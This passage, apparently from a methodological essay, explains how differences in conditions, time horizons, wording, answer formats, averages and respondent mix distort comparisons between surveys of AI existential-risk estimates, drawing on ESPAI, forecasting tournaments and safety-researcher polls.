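The last term is a conditional estimate, and the left-hand side is unconditional. In the following invented example, respondents come to expect AI sooner but don't change their minds about how dangerous it is.

| Invented numbers | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2050 | 30% | 80% |
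| Catastrophe by 2050, given advanced AI by then | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 3% | 8% |

The unconditional estimate more than doubles and the conditional one doesn't move. Joining the two series would be worse than using either. If the first survey published only the unconditional 3% and the second only the conditional 10%, worry would seem to have more than tripled. If they did the reverse, it would seem to have fallen from 10% to 8%. (The example is slightly too tidy. If AI arrives earlier, there are also more years left before 2050 in which something can go wrong, so the middle row should rise a little.)

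We can do the same analysis with real numbers from Joe Carlsmith's calculation. The first of his six factors, 65%, is the chance that it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build the kind of AI he worries about. If he became certain of that and changed nothing else, his total would rise from about 5% to about 8%. Earlier arrival could therefore fully explain his later increase to over 10% only if the extra years before 2070 also raised some of his other factors.

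Anyone compiling survey estimates has to check which kind of AI the condition refers to. In the 2023 ESPAI, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Although the two milestones sound almost identical, P(advanced AI by 2100) would be above 50% using the first and below 50% using the second.

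The sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration gave similar median probabilities, 90% and 88%, for powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing their medians for existential catastrophe by these figures gives conditional risks of roughly 0.13% and 23%, so the disagreement seems to be almost entirely about how dangerous such AI would be. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If that event were the condition instead, much of the disagreement would be about timing.

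After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with their unconditional 0.225% for AI-caused extinction. For the experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates when they assume AGI.

That increase may overstate the effect of the condition. The follow-up question asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause, and in the tournament the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. The broader question could account for some of the increase, or conceivably all of it. When the organisers also asked about 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, but the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. This suggests that the experts expect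 most of the danger to follow soon after AGI.

Some estimates don't fit the formula because they include catastrophes that happen without advanced AI. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reported part of the survey of 75 researchers. A reader pointed out that its broad definition would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if one had been built. One of the organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded that respondents may not have realised this.

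Carlier and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had already happened and say which scenario was responsible. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. These figures are shares of the overall risk, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. If the overall risk is 10%, a scenario with a 12.5% share has a probability of about 1.25%.

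Shares can also produce a false trend. About 69% of the respondents said that, since starting work in the field, they had become less inclined to expect a sudden takeover by a single superintelligence. Carlier and colleagues suggest that some of them may just have come to think another disaster would happen first, so the shift isn't necessarily reassuring.

### Estimates that assume no further safety effort

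A person's unconditional estimate already includes their guess about how hard people will work to prevent a catastrophe. Some published figures instead assume that some or all of this work won't happen. In the 2021 survey, the median rose from about 10% to about 25% when respondents were asked to assume no further work or funding from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism, the movements from which much early AI safety work came. Respondents could still assume that companies and governments would do something, so Astral Codex Ten's description of a world in which nobody makes a directed effort is too broad.

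The 25% equals the safety leaders' median in 2026, so plotting the two together would suggest that specialists' worry had not changed in five years. Plotting the 10% instead would suggest that it had more than doubled. Neither comparison is valid, because the horizons and definitions also differ. But the 10% is at least a forecast of what respondents thought would happen, whereas the 25% applies only to a scenario that few of them expected.

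In 2019, Adam Gleave gave three estimates, ranging from 10–20% with the best safety effort to 60–70% with none from the AI safety community. Combining them into one number requires knowing how likely he thought each level of effort was. With invented weights of 20% for no effort, 60% for a middling effort and 20% for the best one, the midpoints of his ranges average to 37%. With weights of 5%, 45% and 50%, they average to about 26.5%, although his estimate for each level of effort is unchanged.

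### Do people answer the horizon at all?

All of these conversions assume that respondents took the question's time horizon into account, but the 2023 ESPAI gives reason to doubt this. The median answer to its direct question about AI advances was 5% both with no deadline and with a 100-year limit.

The mean answer was 16.2% without the deadline and 14.4% with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +3.9 points, so the deadline may have had no effect or a modest one. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was 47% without the deadline and 41% with it, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. A few people probably adjusted their answers, but too few to move the median.

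This isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of these researchers expected HLMI well within a century, and if the danger comes with HLMI, a 100-year limit removes very little of it. The result is strong evidence against a constant hazard, but it doesn't show whether people ignored the deadline or considered it and found that it made no difference. A third version about the next ten years, given to another random group, would be a much better test.

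Better evidence that forecasters are insensitive to the time horizon comes from subjects other than AI. During the Syrian civil war, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government was to fall within three months, and asked another group about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. At a constant hazard, 40% over three months would become 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant hazard would imply for six months. The Assad question was an extreme case. On other questions, ordinary forecasters adjusted at least somewhat for the period, but still not enough.

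Tetlock and colleagues examined the problem over much longer periods, using forecasts that experts on world politics made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or to see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They gave all three answers together, with a reminder that a cumulative risk can never fall. On average, their probabilities rose by 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and by another 8 from 10 to 25. The compounding formula fitted these answers better than simple addition did. But when an expert's five-year forecast was 10% or more, the later ones usually rose less than compounding required.

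Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters started from their first number and didn't adjust it enough. They also consider that the forecasters may have been right to expect a changing hazard, but doubt that this applies to the period they studied. The data are rough because forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

In 1997 the same project asked 34 people for the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their mean answers with the probabilities implied by a constant hazard, calculated from each group's ten-year figure.

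| Period | 11 proliferation experts | Implied by their ten-year figure | 23 others | Implied by their ten-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers come very close to the formula, and the others' fall far short. Averaging may explain part of the shortfall. Suppose half of a group says 0% for ten years and the other half says 26%, for a mean of 13%. If everyone applies the formula exactly, the first half still says 0% for a century and the second half says 95%. The mean is then about 48%, whereas applying the formula to the 13% mean gives 75%. A compiler should therefore convert each person's answer before averaging. If only a summary is available, it is safer to convert the median, because the formula keeps the answers in the same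 order.

People who see two periods side by side generally distinguish between them. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also clearly distinguished 2030 from 2100. The time horizon is mostly a problem in estimates for a single period, which is what interviews and most surveys produce. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A number used that way may not refer to any particular period, even if the speaker mentions one.

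This makes a mechanical adjustment risky. Suppose two groups have the same opinions and pay no attention to dates. One is asked about the next decade and the other about the period to 2100, and both say 10%. Converting the first group's answer to the longer period at a constant hazard raises it to 54%, creating a 44-point gap between people who agree. Leaving the answers unadjusted would be correct here, but wrong for two groups who had thought carefully about the dates.

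If an estimate covers only one period, the compiler should keep the original number next to the converted range and not draw a trend that depends on the conversion. Forecasts that give probabilities for several dates are far more useful, because the compiler can see how the forecaster spread the risk over time instead of having to assume it.

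## Allowing for wording, answer format and choice of average

Two questions about the same event and period can produce very different estimates. A dramatic example comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament. The economist Ezra Karger, who led the work, describes it in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked them to answer in percentages. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

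The team then went back to the same people with a list of about ten events of known probability, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
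|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. If a pollster had asked for percentages one year and odds in a later year, public fear of extinction would seem to have almost disappeared.

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the second round had a new unit and a list of examples, and people were also answering for the second time. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it, which suggests that the examples mattered. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", in which case 1 in 30 million reflects their belief no better than 2% does.

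Whether people answered in percentages or odds could also have contributed. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey a slight risk might therefore pick a smaller number when answering in odds, but that alone seems unlikely to shrink an answer 600,000-fold.

Karger's example of the problem is Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, Khan said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. A compiler would draw opposite conclusions about how worried she was from her words and from her number.

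### Would AI researchers do the same?

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace calls the experiment's effect extreme and surprising and says that, as far as she knows, it has been seen only once. Even if it were widespread, she adds, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. She also doubts that it applies to AI researchers. If examples of rare events made people sharply lower their estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have come across such examples and given lower estimates than other researchers. In her survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

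That last argument is suggestive at best, because people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to think about it. Grace's other argument, that someone who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 instead of 5, assumes that the person has a tiny number in mind and rounds it. A respondent may have only a vague sense that the disaster is very unlikely but possible. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 99, and on that scale 5 sounds low. Still, she points out that many researchers answer 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also meant a tiny probability.

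Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. At the time of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not tried the method on superforecasters or domain experts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris 2023) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plans to test other ways of eliciting tiny probabilities, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. According to the post, people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until somebody asks about them, and then to overstate them. Because a survey about extinction has to ask about it, the answers could overstate the risk in every format.

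For now, the experiment gives strong reason to doubt the level of the public's estimates and weaker reason to doubt the level of the researchers' estimates. It gives little reason to doubt a trend between two surveys that asked for percentages in the same way, provided the distortion was about the same size in both.

### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Smaller changes of format also affect answers, though less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes an informal poll that asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. People answered in a text box, with a slider or by choosing a button with a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers. Grace and Young suspect that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look more acceptable.

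Ranges also have to be turned into numbers before anyone can average them. Grace and Young used roughly the geometric mean of each range, which is the square root of the product of its ends. For the 5–25% button, that gives √(5 × 25), or about 11%, whereas the midpoint is 15%. A compiler who used the geometric mean for one survey and the midpoint for the other would create an apparent change of about four points for everyone who pressed that button.

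The poll also shows how easily a person's answer can change. People gave a probability, read a short argument and gave a probability again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. One of the arguments was a decoy which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and its effects looked much like those of the others. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If an organiser adds a paragraph of background between two waves, it could therefore change the answers more than several years of news would.

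Evidence from other kinds of forecasting is more reassuring. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied the format in which people predicted the results of economics experiments. Text boxes and sliders gave similar forecasts, and so did different units and reference values. Only the slider's width made a clear difference, with wider sliders producing higher forecasts. But those forecasters were predicting ordinary quantities, and a format that works for these may fail when half the respondents think the answer is close to zero.

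### What researchers name without a prompt

All of these questions mention the disaster to the respondent. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The survey was first published as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that the survey had 4,260 respondents and predates reasoning models. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports how the team sorted the 3,718 answers by topic.

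| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that AI researchers' concerns are far more immediate than headlines about extinction suggest. That is a fair reading of what comes to their minds first. It doesn't contradict ESPAI's median of 5%, because the 3.4% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and was certain that AI would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their main worry, and the share naming existential risk would be zero. They could still think the risk of extinction was serious enough to guard against.

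The reverse can happen too. If 3.4% of researchers were certain of extinction and mentioned nothing else, while the rest put its probability at zero, the open question would give the same 3.4%, but the median probability would be 0%. The open question measures how prominent a worry is, which depends on how likely, bad, near and respectable it seems, and on what else researchers worry about. In a repeat of the survey, fewer researchers could mention existential risk merely because they had become more anxious about jobs.

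The 3.4% is also less certain than it looks. The shares for all the topics add up to about 137%, so one answer could count under several topics, and some of the 3.4% may have listed extinction along with other things. The coders decided where to draw the boundaries between topics. If they had put alignment, control and disempowerment under existential risk, the share could have been as high as 8.4%. AI Impacts adds that the team selected researchers less transparently than ESPAI did and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

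An open question can still show a trend if the organisers repeat it and sort the answers by the same rules. In the US series reported in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of people whose answers showed awareness of the risk rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The post calls the method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 24% by itself, but a rise across four rounds is harder to dismiss. The series measures awareness, though, which news coverage alone could have raised even if everyone who already had an opinion kept the same probability.

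This series should not be merged with a similar one from Great Britain. In 2024 Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults there to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. People are more likely to mention AI when they can list three things than when they can list only one.

### Polls that use words instead of numbers

Most public polls offer verbal answers such as "somewhat likely". In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to cause the end of the human race. The poll did not ask for probabilities, so 44% is the share of respondents who gave those answers, though a newspaper could easily misreport it as Americans' estimate of the chance of doom.

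If everyone takes "likely" to mean a probability above 50%, the mean lies between 22% and 72%. It is lowest if the 44% who said "likely" were barely above 50% and everyone else was at zero (0.44 × 50% = 22%), and highest if the 44% were certain and everyone else was at 50% (44% + 0.56 × 50% = 72%). In practice the range is wider, because people don't share a threshold. Some may call a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale "somewhat likely".

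The share also depends heavily on the task. Three questions from around 2023 all concerned AI as a cause of extinction.

| Task | Share for AI |
|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest cause from a list | 4% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | About 17% |
| Rate how likely AI is to end the human race | 44% ("somewhat" or "very" likely) |

The first figure is from an American survey by Rethink Priorities and the other two are from YouGov. The samples differed, but the figures surely vary mainly because a person can rate nuclear war, climate change and AI all as likely but can name only one of them as the most likely. Anyone who put these results in ascending order and attached dates could mistake them for evidence of growing public alarm.

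Verbal scales hide real changes as well as creating false ones. In the same American survey, 66% of respondents said that extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", the lowest answer available. If their estimates had all risen from one in a million to 1%, they might well have chosen the same answer. When Rethink Priorities instead asked Americans for a numerical probability of extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1% and the median was about 15%. A verbal scale would have missed that skew, and the two results can't be plotted on the same line of a chart.

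A compiler can treat polls with verbal answers as a separate series by tracking the share of respondents who choose a given answer. This requires the same question from the same pollster, preferably preceded by the same questions. YouGov published two American polls on this subject that had little else in common. One asked about AI surpassing human intelligence and about pausing AI research before asking about the end of humanity. The other first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes.

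The second poll also asked how concerned people were about AI ending humanity, but only if they had not already called it impossible. If, say, 20% of people had called it impossible and half of the others were concerned, the published share could be 50% of those asked or 40% of everyone. Anyone comparing two polls with the same headline question should therefore check who was asked it as well as its wording.

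### Ten answers and four averages

Once the wording and format match, the compiler still has to choose an average. Two common choices are the mean and the median, and ESPAI's means have moved while its medians stayed put. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. The calculation multiplies the odds from all n people, takes the nth root to get an average G, and converts this back into a probability:

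G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the average probability is G / (1 + G).

A fourth option is the share of people whose estimate is above some threshold, such as 10%. In this invented example, ten people answer two surveys, and only two change their estimates. One goes from 0.01% to 7%, and the other from 30% to 9%.

| | First survey | Second survey | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.01, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 15, 30, 60% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 15, 60% | |
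| Mean | 12.9% | 11.5% | Down |
| Median | 5% | 6.5% | Up |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.6% | Up |
| Share above 10% | 30% | 20% | Down |

The organiser could truthfully announce that worry had risen by almost two thirds or that the number of worried people had fallen by a third. The mean fell because it depends on changes in percentage points, and the drop from 30% to 9% was larger than the rise from 0.01% to 7%. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, and the person who started at 0.01% raised their estimate 700-fold. The median rose because that person crossed the middle of the group. If they had gone to 70% instead of 7%, the median would have reached only 7%.

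The geometric mean of catastrophe estimates is especially sensitive to extreme answers. If the first person had begun at 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the first survey's geometric figure would have been 2.6% instead of 4.0%, while the mean would have changed by about a thousandth of a percentage point. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric figure zero, and one of exactly 100% makes it impossible to calculate. Since plenty of researchers answer 0%, whoever calculates the figure has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the result depends on which one they choose. The public's second set of answers in Karger's experiment shows how arbitrary such small numbers can be.

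There is some evidence that the median forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median of participants' short-term forecasts was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation. But many of those questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Even if the median predicts well, it may not be the best average for showing whether a group has changed its mind, since it can stay the same when nearly half the members change their forecasts.

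For every survey, a compiler should report the median, the mean, the share of answers above a fixed threshold, and the quartiles (the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list). The compiler should choose a headline measure before anyone looks at the results and use the same one every year. If the measures disagree, as they do here, the compiler should say that the spread of opinion changed but the overall level did not clearly rise or fall. The geometric mean is worth adding only when the individual answers are public, so that readers can try other replacements for zero. Where an old report gives just one average, the comparison has to use that one.

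### Linking an old wording to a new one

Organisers who change a question can keep answers comparable across years by including both versions in one wave of the survey and assigning respondents to them at random. The two groups then differ only by chance, so any gap between their answers that is larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Whoever compiles the comparison can subtract that gap from later answers to the new version.

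| Invented means | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12% | – |
| 2024 | 13% | 16% |
| 2026 | – | 15% |

On this evidence, the change in wording accounts for the whole three-point rise between 2022 and 2026. The new wording added three points by itself in the 2024 wave, so the 2026 result of 15% corresponds to 12% in the old wording, the same as in 2022.

The correction makes the estimated change less precise. Suppose each wave has 1,000 respondents, with 500 for each version in 2024, and answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, about the same as in ESPAI. If the wording never changed, the 95% interval for the change from 2022 to 2026 would extend 1.9 points either side. With the correction it extends 3.3 points, because the gap between the wordings is also estimated, from two groups of 500. An organiser who plans to switch should make the wave that uses both wordings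 as large as possible.

The method assumes that the gap between the wordings stays constant over time. ESPAI allows a rough test, because the gap between the "inability to control" and "AI advances" versions of its direct question was 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023. If the organisers had dropped the "AI advances" version after 2022, a compiler would have estimated its 2023 mean by subtracting 4.8 points from the other version's 19.4%, giving 14.6%. The actual mean was 16.2%, which is 1.6 points higher. Chance could easily produce an error of that size with such a small sample in 2022, so the data are consistent with a constant gap, but the sample was also too small to detect a moderate change.

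The gap between answers to two wordings may change over time. A phrase like "loss of control" may seem vivid when it is new but clichéd three years later. The gap may also grow as people become more worried, so that a wording that adds three points to an average of 12% adds six to an average of 24%. Asking both versions again every few years would reveal these changes. Any correction for wording must also use the same type of average as the estimates it adjusts. In 2023, the gap between ESPAI's two versions was 3.2 points for means but 5 points for medians.

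No correction is reliable between very different answer formats. Suppose the public's median for extinction from any cause later rose from 1 in 15 million to 1 in a million, and a compiler wanted to convert this to a percentage comparable with the original 5%. Adding the old gap in percentage points gives 5%, which shows no rise. Multiplying by the old ratio of 750,000 gives 75%, and multiplying the new odds by the old odds ratio gives 44%. All three calculations assume a constant gap and differ only in how they measure it, so the compiler should keep the two formats as separate series.

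## Separating changed minds from changed respondents

If two estimates match on outcome, horizon, condition, wording and type of average, any remaining gap must come from chance, people changing their minds or a change in who answered. Surveys that ask several groups the same question at about the same time show how much the choice of group can matter, since people have little time to change their minds in between.

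### One question, four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran such a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, in almost the same words as ESPAI's general question. The worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe | Mean for "extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
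| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% | 17% |
| Participants at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% | 28% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% | 31% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% | 20% |
| All | About 550 | 170 (31%) | 18% | 24% |

People at the AGI conferences thought catastrophe was four times as likely as the Greek researchers did. They also gave a high probability to an extremely good outcome, so they weren't simply more pessimistic.

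The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted received 36% of the invitations but sent 68% of the replies. If all four groups had replied at the same rate and each group's mean had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

The mix of respondents also affects apparent trends. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 7% for an "extremely bad" outcome among machine-learning authors, less than half the 18% from about six years earlier. But the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who resemble machine-learning authors more than the conference groups do, already had a combined mean of about 7% in 2013. The match may be partly coincidence, since the definitions of HLMI differed somewhat, but the data provide no evidence that technical researchers became less worried.

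To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did. Müller and Bostrom compared only the forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, so the check doesn't show whether non-respondents would have given different risk estimates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, which he considered biased and a waste of time.

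A newer poll shows an even larger gap between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Before the event, the median estimate among those 89 was in the 40–60% band and the mean was about 50%. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from one in the 2023 ESPAI, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

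Some of that 34-point gap between the means could come from the question. Kestin and Soares had people choose from seven ranges instead of entering their own number, and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In the 75-person survey of safety researchers, a loosely similar assumption, that longtermists and their allies would do no further safety work, raised the mean from 23% to 32%. If the Harvard assumption had the same effect, about 25 points would remain. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023, which may account for some of the difference. But people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not a random sample, so a chart joining the two medians could mislead by showing worry rising tenfold in less than three years.

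### Splitting a change in the average

Anyone who answers in both rounds of a survey is a stayer. Leavers answer only in the earlier round, and entrants only in the later one. The change in the mean between the rounds is then the sum of three parts:

Change in mean = change among stayers  
+ (entrants' share of the later group) × (entrants' mean − stayers' later mean)  
+ (leavers' share of the earlier group) × (stayers' earlier mean − leavers' mean)

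The formula follows from writing each mean as a weighted average. If entrants make up a share *e* of the later group, the later mean is (1 − *e*) × the stayers' mean + *e* × the entrants' mean. This equals the stayers' mean + *e* × (the entrants' mean − the stayers' mean). The earlier mean has the same form, with leavers in place of entrants. Subtracting it reverses the sign of the difference between leavers and stayers, so the stayers come first in the last bracket.

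Suppose a field has 100 veterans, each of whom puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Over the next few years, each of them raises that estimate to 35%, and 300 newcomers arrive who put it at 15%. Nobody leaves. The newcomers make up three quarters of the later group, so the change is

5 + 0.75 × (15 − 35) + 0 = 5 − 15 = −10 points.

The average falls from 30% to 20%, although every veteran became more worried, because the mix of respondents changed. A reporter could accurately write that the field's average estimate had fallen by a third, but readers might wrongly conclude that individual researchers had become less worried.

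Departures can have the opposite effect, because the average rises when people with low estimates leave, even if those who stay have learned nothing new. Suppose the field had also started with 40 people who put the risk at 10% and then left for other work. The original mean would have been 24.3% instead of 30%. Their departure adds (40 / 140) × (30 − 10) = 5.7 points, so the total change is 5 − 15 + 5.7 = −4.3 points.

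The formula works only for means, because medians don't split into parts that add up. In the first version of the example, the median drops from 30% to 15% because the newcomers are now the majority. It would still be 15% if the veterans had changed their estimates to 90%.

At the Harvard event, for example, the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk raised their mean estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%, or 6.4 points. Another 40 people answered only before the talk (31% of the earlier group) and 24 answered only afterwards (21% of the later group). Kestin and Soares left both groups out of their main analysis. If the 40 had averaged 40% and the 24 had averaged 70%, the mean for everyone who answered would have risen by about 12.4 points, and nearly half of that rise would have come from the change in who answered.

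An "entrant" in a larger survey may be new to the field, may have worked in it for years without being on the earlier invitation list, or may have ignored the first invitation and accepted the second. ESPAI reached established researchers it hadn't invited before when its organisers went from two publication venues to six. All of these entrants change the average in the same way, but only those new to the field are evidence of how the field itself has changed.

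### Four surveys of people who work on AI safety

The field of AI safety is where this problem is worst, because it has grown quickly and nobody has surveyed it twice in the same way. Four surveys between 2008 and 2026 come closest to a series. (The answers in the 75-person survey date from August 2020, although its results came out in 2021.)

| Survey | Invited | Replied | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
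|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, July 2008 | Not reported | Not reported | Human extinction through superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% | Not reported |
| Safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | 135 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, May 2021 | About 117 | 44 (38%) | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been, through too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
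| The same 44 people | | | The same loss, through AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Not reported | 59 who agreed to publication | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The medians from 2008 and 2026, which seem to show a fivefold rise, come from different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked the Oxford participants about the risk of extinction from any cause before 2100, and that median was 19%. The summit's organisers didn't limit the cause either, so the closer comparison is between 19% and 25%. Even this small increase may be misleading, because the 2026 question also covers disempowerment. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

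Worry about AI may still have risen. The Oxford participants put the risk from AI at 5%, the same as for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, and the risk from all wars combined at 4%. If the 2026 attendees were thinking mostly of AI, its share of the total has risen a lot. But they gave only a single number, so we can't tell how much of it they attributed to AI.

The 2020 and 2021 surveys are more instructive because they were only nine months apart. Many of the same organisations received both, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Opinion had little time to change, yet the medians were 10% and 30% (or 20% on the other question). If differences between two surveys can make a field's worry appear to triple in nine months, a change from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026 is not good evidence that anyone changed their mind. If the comparison started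 from the 30% in 2021 instead, worry would seem to have fallen.

### Aird's puzzle

Michael Aird, who had compiled the database of existential risk estimates, tried to explain why the 2021 answers were so high. He ranked them about fourth among about 15 earlier estimates, although many of those came from people at the same organisations. He considered whether the definitions differed, the earlier estimates covered shorter periods, the survey had attracted unusually pessimistic people, optimists had been more willing to publish, or the difference was random noise. None of these effects seemed to him large enough to explain the gap.

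Another researcher suggested that people give lower probabilities in public to avoid looking strange. Aird replied that anonymous surveys should then produce higher figures than signed statements, and that three earlier anonymous surveys had not. He came to suspect that something peculiar to this survey had either attracted people with high estimates or made people more inclined to give them. The survey's organiser, who worked at MIRI, had already offered some possible explanations. Respondents knew that the organiser was very worried about AI, and some had been following the online argument about AI that prompted the survey.

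The organiser also thought that optimists found it easier to publish, because they sounded like sober scientists when they called a risk small but worth attention, whereas anyone who called it large sounded like a crank. By September 2026 the incentives looked rather different. Selective publication can evidently bias the published estimates upward or downward, and the direction may change over time.

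The mix of respondents explains part of Aird's puzzle. Five of the 27 people who named their employer in 2021 worked at MIRI, and those five had a mean of 80% on the question about deployers' intentions, compared with about 28% for the other 22. In the 2020 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. If MIRI's share had been that small in 2021, the mean for all 27 would have been 29% instead of 37%. The mean in 2020 was 23%, so the different mix accounts for more than half of the 14-point gap, assuming that the people who named an employer resemble the rest.

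This explanation does not fit the medians. Without MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation, the 2021 median was still 26%, well above 10%. The answer format may have mattered. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal, while those in 2021 entered a number. The 2020 organisers also looked for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk, whereas the 2021 survey went to anyone at the chosen organisations who had done much work on long-term AI topics.

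The gap between two nearly simultaneous surveys has at least three plausible sources, only one of which is measurable. The gap between either survey and the 2026 survey has the same plausible sources, plus roughly five years of events.

### Whom does the 2026 survey represent?

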